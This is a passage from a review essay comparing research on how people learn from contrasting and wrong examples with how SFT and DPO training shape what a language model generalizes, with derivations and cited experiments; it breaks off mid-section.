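Since both groups had the same contrasting cases, contrast in the materials alone cannot have produced the difference. Students also needed a task that made them compare the cases. The loss function has a similar role in training a language model. A file of chosen and rejected answers contains the same contrasts whatever the training method, but imitation training on the chosen answers never uses them.

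The experiments still changed two things at once, because the students who invented had a different task and also received the explanation later. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that they had not isolated the effect of each. They expected inventing to work less well on a worksheet without contrasts, but did not test this.

Chase, Malkiewich and Kumar (2018) came closer to varying the contrast itself in *Contrasting Cases Enhance Transfer of Physics Knowledge from an Engineering Design Task*. They asked 63 graduate students to build a Lego beam that would project 10.5 inches from a table without falling. Partway through, some students studied sets of structures that balanced at different points. Others studied only the best structure from each set, and the rest kept building. All later read the same passage about centre of mass.

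Some students saw only the best example structures and others also saw weaker ones, which resembles the choice between imitation and pairwise training. The students who saw the weaker structures did better on near transfer, such as explaining how to tip a seesaw with a duck at each end. The three groups did equally well on far transfer, such as explaining how a sculpture that seems to defy gravity stays up.

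Students given contrasting cases were also no more likely to notice the underlying principle, though students who did notice it did better on far transfer whichever group they were in. Chase and colleagues suggest that one hour of work was too little to affect far transfer. They also asked the students with contrasting cases how each new design would differ from the last, so even the gain on near transfer may be partly due to that extra prompt.

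### Comparing two correct cases

People can also learn to transfer by comparing examples that are all correct. Gick and Holyoak (1983) studied this with a problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. People who had just read a story about a general who divides an army so that it can converge on a fortress seldom saw the connection. Most could solve the problem when given a hint to use the story, so their difficulty was in noticing the shared structure rather than applying it.

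People who compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to solve the doctor's problem without a hint. If one story is about soldiers and the other about putting out a fire, neither soldiers nor fire can be essential to the solution, but both stories share the idea of converging from several sides. The wedge-topped arch in Winston's lesson similarly showed that the top of an arch need not be a brick.

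Learners often don't compare examples on their own. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught students negotiation strategies through examples. Students asked to draw an analogy between the examples transferred the strategy more often than students who weren't asked to. The researchers warned that people may fail to compare two cases even when the cases are side by side, as the videos of students with the density formula also showed.

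Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013) combined the results of many studies on comparing cases in a meta-analysis. Learners who compared cases generally did better than those who studied cases one at a time or had more traditional lessons. The benefit was larger when teachers asked learners to look for similarities and when teachers gave the principle after the comparison. The result about timing agrees with Schwartz and Bransford's finding that a lecture helped most after students had analysed the data.

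Teachers can also create contrast through the order of examples. They can mix examples from different categories, which is called interleaving, or finish one category before starting the next, which is called blocking. Brunmair and Richter (2019) found in a meta-analysis that interleaving helped most when people learned to recognize painters' styles, helped less in mathematics, and did worse than blocking for lists of words. Its advantage was larger when the categories were similar, as we would expect if interleaving works by exposing small differences between them.

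These results suggest that pairwise training of language models would be more fairly compared with imitation training on good answers that share the disposition and vary in everything else than with imitation training on a narrow set. The varied answers would give imitation training some of the advantages of comparison, provided the model uses what they have in common.

### Right and wrong models of behaviour

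Training in social skills is the closest human parallel to instilling a disposition in a language model. In a method called behaviour modelling, trainees watch people act out a skill such as handling a complaint, memorize the main points, rehearse the skill and receive feedback. The method draws on the social learning theory of the psychologist Albert Bandura, who thought learning by error was wasteful. Most trainers use only good performances, reasoning that a bad one doesn't show trainees what to do.

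Little evidence supported this custom. Russ-Eft and Zucchelli, in *When Wrong is Alright*, found only one study on the effect of negative models, a 1977 study of counsellor training that favoured good models alone. Baldwin (1988), in *Effects of Stimulus Variability on Trainee Outcomes*, criticized that study because the amount of training differed between conditions, and ran a more careful experiment.

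Baldwin trained 72 undergraduates in assertive communication. Each attended one two-and-a-half-hour session, read six rules for assertive behaviour and watched four videos. In the good videos an actor followed the rules, and in the bad ones the actor broke them. The videos showed two scenes, A and B, and the sessions differed only in which of four sequences of videos the students watched.

| Training | First video | Second video | Third video | Fourth video |
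|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scene, good model only | A, good | A, good | A, good | A, good |
| Two scenes, good models only | A, good | B, good | A, good | B, good |
| One scene, good and bad models | A, good | A, bad | A, good | A, bad |
| Two scenes, good and bad models | A, good | A, bad | B, good | B, bad |

The trainees then took three tests of behaviour. Straight after the session they had to reproduce the good performance in scene A. A month later they acted out a new situation on camera. As they left, thinking the study was over, each met a supposed friend of the experimenter, who followed a script to press them to buy a bundle of business magazines for \$72.50. Raters later used recordings to score how assertively the trainees had responded.

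Trainees who had seen bad models were worse at reproducing the good performance, did no better or worse in the new role-play, and dealt more assertively with the salesman. Whether trainees had seen bad models accounted for 25% of the variation in scores on the reproduction test and 23% on the sales test. It made little difference to scores on a written test of the rules.

Trainees who watched bad videos may have been worse at reproduction simply because they had less time to watch good ones. Two of the four sequences help to test this, because both showed the good version of scene A twice. One also showed a bad version of scene A, and the other also showed a good version of the second scene. Trainees who saw the bad version were still worse at reproducing scene A and better at resisting the salesman, and both differences were statistically significant. Replacing the second good scene with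 a bad version of the first apparently made reproduction worse and transfer better.

Adding a second good scene had no effect on performance in the sales test. Variety among good examples therefore can't explain the result, though two scenes provide little variety. The good and bad versions of a scene were also much more alike than two separate scenes, since they shared the setting and the main character. But they were not strictly minimal pairs, because the actor in a bad video could break several of the six rules.

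Baldwin's experiment is suggestive but weak evidence. Each condition had only 18 people. Baldwin had planned to test the effect of variety in general, and labelled the separate analysis of bad models exploratory because so many comparisons raise the risk of a false positive. The two tests of transfer also gave conflicting results. Baldwin suggests two explanations, that trainees were nervous in front of the camera and that the role-play, unlike the sales pitch, could not cost them any money. Either is plausible, but Baldwin proposed them only after seeing the results. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, only the sales pitch changed the functional context.

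The sales test also measured transfer in only one direction, because the offer was bad for every student and the raters gave points for assertive responses. A student who had become stubborn about everything might have scored as well as one who had learned when to resist. An evaluation of caution would have the same gap if it included no gambles worth taking.

Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan (2005) did a meta-analysis of research on behaviour modelling. The method had large effects on knowledge and skill but only modest effects on behaviour at work, according to *Behavior Modeling Training*, a summary by the American workforce-development centre QIC-WD. Taylor and colleagues found more transfer to the job in studies where trainees saw both good and bad models. This agrees with Baldwin's sales test, although programmes that used bad models may have differed from the rest in other ways.

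Bad models do not always make people worse at reproducing the trained skill. Behaviorist Book Club reprints the abstract of a 2026 study in which six trainees learned procedures from videos with a spoken commentary. Five of the six followed a procedure more accurately when its video included wrong examples as well as right ones. The commentary may have helped by telling the trainees how to interpret each example. The study did not test transfer to new tasks.

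### Learning from one's own errors

The trainees in these studies watched someone else make mistakes, whereas trainees in error management training make their own. A person learning a computer program, for example, gets basic information and a set of difficult tasks, but no instructions for completing them. The trainer repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The usual alternative is to give trainees step-by-step instructions that lead to the right result and leave little room for mistakes.

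Such errors are more like on-policy rejected answers than Baldwin's videos are, because they show what this particular learner tends to get wrong. Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. On average, error management training beat the alternatives by 0.44 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.56 on tests given after training, and 0.80 on tasks that differed in structure from the training tasks, so that people had to adapt what they had learned.

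The advantage may be absent, or even reversed, during training. *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, a dissertation from the University of Giessen, includes an experiment in which people told to avoid errors did better during training but worse on new kinds of task. Keith and Frese point to a similar reversal in a 1979 study of movement skills. People who practised three movements in separate blocks did better during practice than people who practised them in random order, but worse on a later transfer task. The method that transfers less can therefore produce better performance during training, as it did for reproduction in Baldwin's experiment.

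Some studies found the opposite. In one that used an electronic search task, people who followed set steps did better than those with error management training by about 0.75 standard deviations. In another, on decision-making, people told to avoid errors did better by 0.50. Results may vary partly because learners can't always tell when they have made a mistake. Software often makes a mistake visible at once, but a poor decision may have no immediate sign. The Giessen dissertation, which pooled 23 studies, reports an average advantage of 0.57 for error management training on tasks with clear feedback.

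These studies do not separate the effect of errors from the effect of exploration, because people who follow set steps make fewer mistakes and also explore less. Other studies compare error management training with free exploration. Both groups work without guidance, but only one hears that errors are useful, so the comparison varies how learners view their mistakes, not whether they make any. Keith and Frese conclude that exploration and encouragement both contribute to the benefit, and argue that encouragement helps people stay calm and reflect on what went wrong. A language model in DPO training needs no encouragement, so this part of the benefit may not carry over.

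### Wrong solutions in worked examples

A teacher can also show students a complete solution with a mistake in it. Students then see the error without making it, but they have to understand why it is wrong. Grosse and Renkl (2007) studied such examples in lessons on probability. A mixture of correct and incorrect solutions improved far transfer for students with good prior knowledge, while students with little prior knowledge did better with correct solutions only. Marking the errors helped these weaker students.

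The cards that Bruner and colleagues used suggest why prior knowledge matters. Students who know that a solution is wrong can infer that at least one step is wrong. They can find the faulty step quickly if they can check most of the steps, but if they can't check any, they have to suspect them all. Marking the faulty step removes this difficulty.

Prior knowledge does not always determine whether students benefit from incorrect examples. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) had some children learn about decimals by comparing correct solutions with incorrect ones, while others compared two correct solutions. The children who saw incorrect solutions learned more, even if they had known little beforehand. A common mistake about decimals, such as treating 0.25 as larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7, may be easier to recognize than a flaw in an argument about probability. Students of different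 ability also gained from contrasting cases without errors. In the second density experiment, inventors with below-average science grades used ratios on the trampoline problem 40.9% of the time, compared with 32.9% for students with above-average grades who had the formula first.

### How often transfer appears at all

The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued in 1993 that transfer is rare, and that in many experiments reported as showing it, researchers had practically told people to use what they learned earlier. Gick and Holyoak's hint illustrates the problem, since few people applied the story about the general until they were told it was relevant, and then most could.

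The classroom results are consistent with much of Detterman's case. In the density experiments, about half of the inventors failed to use ratios on the trampoline problem, even after four lessons built around ratios. Schwartz and Bransford's most successful students made fewer than half of the possible predictions. Contrasting cases did not help with far transfer in the Lego experiment. Schalk and colleagues tested the approach in ninth-grade classrooms and did not find that inventing from cases was generally better.

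Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the usual way of teaching explains some failures of transfer. They examined 70 articles on transfer in mathematics and science from 2003 to 2008. In 75% of the studies, every group of students heard the method or principle before trying any problems. If an early explanation stops students from looking for the deep structure, most of these studies compared versions of a weak method. Transfer would then look rarer than it would be with better teaching, but this does not show that contrast reliably produces transfer.

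### What each comparison isolates

A training method can combine four ingredients: a contrast, an incorrect example, the learner's own analysis, and an explanation afterwards. In the table, "varied" means the groups differed in that ingredient, and "same" means they did not.

| Comparison | Contrast | Wrong example | Own analysis | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dibble: comparing letters or copying them | Varied | None | Varied | Same |
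| Schwartz and Bransford: analysing data or reading the results | Same | None | Varied | Same |
| Schwartz and Bransford: analysis with or without a lecture | Same | None | Same | Varied |
| Schwartz and colleagues: inventing an index or applying a formula | Same | None | Varied | Varied |
| Chase and colleagues: several structures or only the best | Varied | Weaker ones added | Same | Same |
| Baldwin: a bad version of one scene or a second good scene | Varied | Varied | Same | None |
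| Keith and Frese: exploration with or without praise for errors | None | Errors in both groups | Same | None |
| Durkin and Rittle-Johnson: a wrong and a right solution or two right ones | Same | Varied | Same | Same |

Durkin and Rittle-Johnson come closest to isolating the effect of wrongness, since all the children in their study compared two solutions. But a right and a wrong solution may differ more clearly in the feature that matters than two right ones do. DPO has the same problem, because the rejected answer is both different from the preferred one and worse, and the two effects are hard to separate. A teacher can show students two good answers without telling them to avoid either, but a DPO pair must mark one answer as rejected, so a model trained on two equally good answers would learn an arbitrary preference. Varied good answers in imitation training are therefore more likely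 than rejected answers in DPO to give models the benefits that people get from comparing correct cases.

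## Bayesian accounts of counterexamples, 2001 to 2019

The classroom experiments could not fully separate the effect of a wrong example from that of a merely different one. Bayesian models of learning suggest why wrongness itself might matter. In these models, a learner assigns a degree of belief to each of several hypotheses about where a property applies, then shifts belief toward those that made the evidence more likely. That likelihood depends on how the evidence arose. Any counterexample can rule out hypotheses, but one that a teacher chose on purpose is also a clue to what the teacher wanted to convey.

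### The size principle

In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths set out a model of this kind for positive examples. Each hypothesis $h$ is a set of items that might share the property, and $|h|$ is the number of items in it. Under an assumption called strong sampling, the examples are random draws from the true set. The probability of seeing a particular series $X$ of $n$ examples is then

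$$P(X \mid h) = \begin{cases} 1/|h|^{n} & \text{if } h \text{ contains every example} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The learner multiplies this by its prior belief in $h$, then rescales so that all the beliefs sum to one. Its belief that a new item has the property is the total belief in the hypotheses that include that item. According to the size principle, if two hypotheses both fit the examples, the smaller one gains more, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

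*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a game in which a computer program produces whole numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule. Suppose the program produces 2, 16 and 4, and a player considers only "powers of two", which has 7 members, and "even numbers", which has 50. If the player starts with equal belief in both, the odds in favour of powers of two are 50 to 7, or about 7 to 1, after the first number. After three numbers they are $(50/7)^3$, or about 364 to 1, because it would be a strange coincidence for a program that produces any even number to give three powers of two in a row. Belief that the program would also produce 12 falls from 12% after one number to 0.3% after three.

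The coincidence doesn't favor either hypothesis under weak sampling, where someone picks items without regard to the rule and then reports whether each one fits. Both hypotheses predict the label "fits" for 2, 16 and 4, so they stay equally likely however many such numbers appear. Young children seem to respond to how examples are chosen. *Accentuate the negative* (Lawson, Sipone and Harris, 2023) describes an earlier study in which three-year-olds saw three kinds of pepper with a new name. The children kept the name for peppers if they believed someone had chosen the examples deliberately, but used it more broadly if they believed the choice was random.

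Like Horning's result, the size principle eases the difficulty raised by Gold's theorem. It also implies that more good examples can reduce transfer. Someone who read a thousand cautious answers, all about small sums of money, would have some reason to suspect that the caution applied only to small sums.

### How a counterexample can widen a rule

A counterexample usually makes people less willing to generalize, but it could also make them more willing. Suppose a piece by Mozart has some effect on the brain. A listener assigns a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that only Mozart's music has the effect, 0.3 to the hypothesis that all classical music does, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that all music does. The last two include Bach, so the listener's probability that a Bach piece has the effect is 0.6. The listener then learns that a certain rock song does not have the effect.

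A listener who only eliminates hypotheses rules out "all music" and keeps the other two in the same proportion. Belief in Bach falls to $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43, because "all music" had supported it.

Suppose a helpful teacher picked the rock song. If classical music had the effect, a rock song would be a natural way to show where the effect stops, and the teacher might choose it with probability 0.6. If only Mozart had the effect, another classical composer would show the limit better, so that probability might be only 0.1. The listener multiplies each belief by the matching probability, which gives $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ for classical music and $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ for Mozart only. The belief that Bach has the effect rises to $0.18/0.22$, or about 0.82.

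| Hypothesis | Belief before the rock song | After elimination alone | After a helpful teacher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart only | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Classical music | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| All music | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bach has the effect** | **0.60** | **0.43** | **0.82** |

The probabilities are made up, but the calculation shows how strong the evidence must be. With these starting beliefs, the listener's belief in Bach rises only if the teacher is more than twice as likely to pick the rock song under "classical music" as under "Mozart only". If the ratio is below two, the listener becomes less sure about Bach.

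Ruling out hypotheses can widen a rule even without a teacher, if the hypotheses overlap rather than nest. For example, "music by people whose names begin with M" could replace "all music", and the rock song could be by Metallica. The probability that the rule includes Bach starts at 0.3, since only "classical music" includes him. The song rules out the rule about names, and the probability rises to 0.43. The first letter of a name is a surface feature, as is the length of an answer. A rejected answer that is short but reckless can likewise widen what a model learns, by ruling out "be short".

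### What the learner assumes about the source

Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, extended the Bayesian model to negative examples. If someone decides to give a negative example and picks it at random from the items without the property, the size principle reverses. In a domain of $N$ items, the chance of picking a particular one is

$$P(d^- \mid h) = \frac{1}{N - |h|}$$

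where $d^-$ is the negative example and $h$ excludes it. A larger $h$ leaves fewer items to pick from, so the example favours the largest hypothesis that survives. The effect is weak when the hypotheses are small parts of the domain. With 100 sounds, of which 10 are classical music and 50 are music of any kind, a random sound without the effect favours "all music" over "classical music" by 90 to 50. With a million sounds and the same two categories, the odds hardly move.

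People rarely choose counterexamples at random, so Voorspoels and colleagues added a model of a helpful source. In it, the source chooses a negative example in proportion to how strongly a learner who saw it would then believe the right hypothesis:

$$P(d^- \mid h) \propto P(h \mid d^-)$$

To keep this reasoning from becoming circular, they ran it for only one step, starting from a random choice among negatives. They applied the three assumptions to a learner who knows that Mozart's music has the effect and then learns that the sound of a falling rock does not. The last column below shows the learner's total belief in the hypotheses that include the rock band Nirvana.

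| How the learner thinks the negative fact arose | Classical music | All music | Nirvana has the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing it | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| A random fact about some sound | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| A random pick from sounds without the effect | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| A helpful person's choice | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The falling rock counterexample supports "all music" because a helpful person who had only classical music in mind would have mentioned something more similar to it, such as Metallica. How similar the counterexample is to classical music therefore determines how far the learner extends the rule.

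### Experiments that found widening

Kalish and Lawson (2007), in *Negative evidence and inductive generalisation*, tested preschoolers, older children and adults. In one problem, a wolf has one kind of ears and a lion has another, and participants judge whether a second wolf has the same kind as the first. Adding a negative example to a positive one made people more willing to generalize, and the younger children relied most on negative examples. The results for adults were less clear.

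Heussen, Voorspoels and colleagues (2011), in *Raising argument strength using negative evidence*, tested for the effect in adults using explicit negative examples. They asked 32 students which of two arguments gave better reasons to believe a conclusion. In one pair, the shorter argument had the premise that Shostakovich's music has a property and the conclusion that Bach's music has it too. The longer argument added the premise that the music of the rock band AC/DC does not. Students preferred the longer argument in nearly half of the cases like this one. They preferred it in just under a fifth of cases when the negative example was from the same subcategory as the other items, such as another classical composer.

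A preference near 50% could mean that students thought the extra fact was irrelevant and guessed. A second experiment, with 121 students, therefore included a plainly irrelevant negative, the falling rock. Students preferred the longer argument less often with the rock than with AC/DC, so guessing does not explain the result. In a third experiment, 14 students rated each conclusion before and after the negative fact. They reported a stronger conclusion in 34% of cases when the fact came from another subcategory and in 6% when it came from the same one. The most common response to facts from another subcategory was no change.

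Voorspoels and colleagues ran a similar test with 175 students, but hearing that Metallica's music lacked the property did not produce the rise in belief about Bach. That belief was already high, which left little room for an increase. A more distant negative, such as the falling rock, did make students more willing to extend the property to another subcategory, such as from Mozart to Nirvana. Students who heard such a negative gave this a 54% chance, compared with 35% among those who knew only about the first item. The rules that students wrote down also widened, from narrow categories to the widest one that the negative allowed. A second experiment found a smaller effect with animals, where learning that magpies lacked a property of dogs made students more willing to extend it to donkeys.

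The most direct test of the helpful-source explanation varied what participants believed about where the negative fact came from. Of 200 online workers, some heard that people in an earlier experiment had judged the fact helpful. Others picked one of 49 face-down cards on the screen and saw the same fact whichever card they chose. The negative fact widened generalization by 0.41 standard deviations when it seemed helpful and by a negligible 0.07 when it seemed random. The groups also saw different filler questions, which made each story more believable, so the difference reflects the fillers as well as the story.

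Lawson and colleagues found a similar pattern in 97 children aged three to five. The children heard, for example, that hawks have a certain kind of bones and donkeys do not, and then said whether seagulls have them. They extended the property 70% of the time if the experimenter had picked the pictures to teach them, and 52% if the experimenter had grabbed the pictures without looking. When the donkeys had the property too, how the experimenter chose the pictures made no significant difference (57% against 52%).

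The type of negative example and the competence of the person who supplies it also matter. *The Contrast Diversity Effect* (2020) reports that more varied negatives led people to generalize further from a single item, provided that all the negatives came from one category that obviously shared a parent category with the target. In *Teachers Know Best*, adults judging which examples would be useful preferred close negatives to distant ones only when a competent person supplied them.

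Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons responded to a narrower range of tones after training in which silence went unrewarded. In *Negative evidence and inductive reasoning in generalization of associative learning*, Lee and colleagues (2019) found the opposite effect in people, using a comparable arrangement with a negative stimulus that looked quite unlike the positive one. People who saw both stimuli generalized more widely than people who saw only the positive one. This may be because people take the negative stimulus as a hint from the experimenter, which a pigeon has no grounds to do.

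These experiments support the claim that a counterexample widens a generalization when the learner assumes it was chosen to mark a boundary, though only as far as that boundary. The effect also depends on knowing the categories, since a listener who has never heard of classical music cannot infer that a rock song marks its edge. Voorspoels and colleagues leave open how far the effect holds in less familiar domains.

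### Does gradient training make this inference?

Gradient training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to lower its loss, so a model can be sensitive to why someone chose an example only if the loss or the model's existing knowledge makes it so. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, observe that machine learning commonly treats training data as independent random samples, whereas human teachers select helpful examples. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, point out that ordinary gradient descent amounts to finding the parameters that make randomly sampled data most likely, and makes no use of the fact that a teacher selected the data.

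Yuan and colleagues added the missing inference about the teacher's choices. At each step their teacher picks one example from a batch that the learner can also see. The learner then favours parameters under which the example's label is likely and a helpful teacher would probably have picked that example over the others. They proved that this speeds up learning under certain conditions, but their proofs concern simple models with convex losses and don't show that what is learned transfers more widely. The learner also needs to know what the teacher could have chosen instead.

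The DPO loss depends on the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen answer, given the two answers in the pair. It has no term for the probability that a developer would select that rejected answer from all the bad ones available, which makes this weak sampling in the terms used above. A rejected answer counts against rules that would favour it, but nothing in the loss leads the model to treat it as the edge of a category.

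Imitation training contains a version of the size principle, but only for answers. A model that spreads its probability evenly over $|h|$ possible answers has a loss of $\log |h|$ on each good answer among them, so a narrower set that still fits has a lower loss. If every prompt concerns small sums, a person might take that as evidence that caution stops at large ones, but the SFT loss does not reflect this evidence because it only measures the probability of answers given the prompts. These conclusions about DPO and SFT come from reasoning about the formulas, not from experiments.

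A language model could still have learned to reason about teachers from the human writing it trained on. The available tests prompt models rather than update their parameters. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave the number game and a similar game about cities to five models, including GPT-4o, and found no strong evidence of the size principle when they only asked for an answer. The effect appeared when the prompt listed the relevant properties of each number or city. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, likewise found that people could generalize from a single number while language models needed more. Newer models may do better, but even a model that reasons this way about a prompt might not do so when training changes its parameters.

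Building the inference into training would also carry a risk. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studied machines that learn goals from people's behaviour. It proved that when a machine may be wrong about whether a person is teaching, taking the behaviour literally is more robust than assuming that they are. In much preference data, the rejected answer is just the worse of two that a model wrote, so a learner would be wrong to read it as a deliberate boundary. A developer who writes a minimal pair is teaching, but DPO handles that pair like any other. Unless the model makes the inference itself, the pair helps only by eliminating wrong rules.

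## What a rejected answer changes inside a language model, 2019 to 2026

A contrasting pair of examples excludes any rule that treats both alike, but is consistent with every rule that separates them correctly. Before DPO, language-processing researchers tested how much such pairs could improve classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories.

### Edited texts as minimal pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn film reviews into minimal pairs by reversing the opinion in each one, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and the rating from three stars to eight. The table shows how accurately two classifiers told good reviews from bad.

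| Training reviews | Linear, originals | Linear, edited | BERT, originals | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both, 3,400 in all | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier adds up a weight for each word. After training on the original reviews alone, it did little better than chance on the edited ones, partly because it relied on words such as "horror" and "romantic". "Horror" is more common in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, but neither word expresses a judgment of the film. The workers had no reason to edit such words, so in the combined set each one appears about equally often under both labels and predicts neither. BERT, a pretrained language model, was less affected, perhaps because it had already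 seen text in which those patterns did not hold.

Training on both sets also beat training on the same number of original examples in 14 of 15 comparisons on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews, for example, was 85.1% instead of 80.0%.

The method did less well on natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. According to *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), adding edited examples improved results on new kinds of text, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples. Sometimes the edited examples made classifiers less robust.

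Joshi and He (2021) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. For example, the sentence "The two children are eating something" follows from a description of two children eating pizza. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, both sentences in every pair give the same number of children. Training on these pairs then encourages a classifier to use the number no more than an irrelevant word like "horror", although the number also matters. Joshi and He proved that, for a simple linear model, editing only some of the features that matter can make the model perform worse than no editing at all.

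They then trained classifiers on one kind of edit and tested them on others. Every training set had 1,400 examples.

| Training set | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edited examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Half from replacing words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Half from inserting words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one kind of edit improved accuracy on that kind and reduced it on the others. Replacing whole phrases, a broader kind of edit, carried over better. When Joshi and He mixed more kinds of edit into a training set of fixed size, accuracy on a different collection of texts rose. The edits also strengthened an existing surface pattern in the data. Sentences with a word such as "not" were most often contradictions in the original examples, and even more often in the edited ones. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on sentences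 where a negation was irrelevant.

The same could happen with a disposition. If the two answers in every pair about backups differ only in whether the assistant checks for a second copy, the pairs don't train a model to check who owns the files, which is also part of caution.

### Why shared features cancel

The arithmetic of training shows why pairs behave in this way. It is simplest in a log-linear model, which scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

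$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta \cdot f(x,y')}}$$

Here $f(x,y)$ lists the features of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ lists the weights. The sum in the denominator covers all possible answers. The gradient of an answer's log-probability, which is the direction that raises it fastest, is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = f(x,y) - \bar f_\theta(x)$$

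where $\bar f_\theta(x)$ is the average of the features over the answers the model would give. Imitation training (SFT) therefore moves the weights in proportion to

$$f(x,y_w) - \bar f_\theta(x)$$

DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one by equal amounts. The model's average appears in both gradients and cancels, which leaves

$$\beta\, w\, \big(f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l)\big), \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta(x,y_l) - s_\theta(x,y_w))\big)$$

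The factor $w$ starts at one half and shrinks toward zero as the margin between the answers widens. Any feature that the two answers share also cancels.

Suppose an answer has a deep feature, caution, and a surface feature, shortness, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. The untrained model gives all four combinations equal probability, so each feature averages one half. The chosen answer is cautious and short. The table leaves out the common factor $\beta w$.

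| Training | What the chosen answer is compared with | Push toward caution | Push toward shortness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The model's average answer | ½ | ½ |
| DPO | A reckless, short answer | 1 | 0 |
| DPO | A reckless, long answer | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | A cautious, long answer | 0 | 1 |
| DPO | Another cautious, short answer | 0 | 0 |

The minimal pair in the second row changes only the weight on caution. The pair in the third row differs in both features, so DPO increases the weight on shortness as much as the weight on caution, as SFT does.

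The difference shows up on a prompt where the cautious answer is a long checklist and the reckless one is "Yes." If the minimal pair raises only the weight on caution to 2, the model gives the checklist a probability of 44% and "Yes" 6%. If the weights on caution and shortness both rise to 2, the checklist and "Yes" each get about 10%, and short, cautious answers get most of the rest.

SFT also depends on a comparison, between the good answer and what the model already tends to do. If the model already gave short answers 90% of the time, SFT on this example would push it toward shortness by only 0.1. SFT is therefore most likely to teach a surface feature when the good answers come from a source whose style differs from the model's own.

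Both deep and surface features cancel when they are the same within each pair. For this reason, Kaushik and colleagues' classifiers stopped using "horror" and Joshi and He's classifiers stopped using the number of children.

### The information lies in the selection

The four DPO rows of the table cover every answer the untrained model could give, and all four are equally likely. Their average push is one half toward caution and one half toward shortness, which is the same as the push from SFT. At the start of training, a rejected answer drawn at random from the model therefore adds nothing to SFT on average.

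This holds for any network, not just log-linear ones. Averaged over a model's own answers, the gradient of the log-probability is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

At the start of training, $w$ is one half for every pair, so the rejected half of the DPO gradient averages to zero and the chosen half is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. The rejected half still varies from pair to pair, so DPO would need more examples to reach the same result.

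Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, extended the argument to the rest of training for the case where every rejected answer is a fresh sample from the current model. In that case, when $\beta$ is small, DPO is approximately SFT plus a weak penalty for drifting from the reference model. They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model and a fixed set of good answers. DPO with fresh samples scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, and further SFT on the same good answers scored 35.8. On grade-school mathematics, DPO scored 79.7 and SFT scored 79.5.

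So anything a rejected answer adds on average must come from how someone selected it. In the backup example, suppose a judge keeps only the model's reckless samples as rejected answers. Half of those are short and half are long, so the average push is 1 toward caution and ½ toward shortness. If the judge keeps only reckless answers that are also short, the push toward shortness disappears. If the judge always picks the worst answer, and the worst answers happen to be long as well as reckless, the selection cancels none of the push toward shortness.

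How the loss uses the rejected answers also matters. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared pairwise methods such as DPO with pointwise ones, which use the same pairs but raise the chosen answer and lower the rejected one without regard to the gap between them. With every method carefully tuned, the choice between pairwise and pointwise mattered most, and no alternative did better than DPO. The researchers attribute the difference to biases specific to each prompt. A pairwise loss can cancel a bias that affects both answers, whereas a pointwise loss has to fit it. The tests covered instruction-following and mathematics, so they support this explanation but do not measure how far a disposition transfers.

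### What changes later in training and in real networks

In most DPO training the rejected answers stay fixed while the model changes. Once the model has nearly stopped giving them, they no longer stand for its average behaviour, and DPO and SFT separate. Pan and colleagues derived where DPO would end up if it reached the lowest possible loss, assuming that chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

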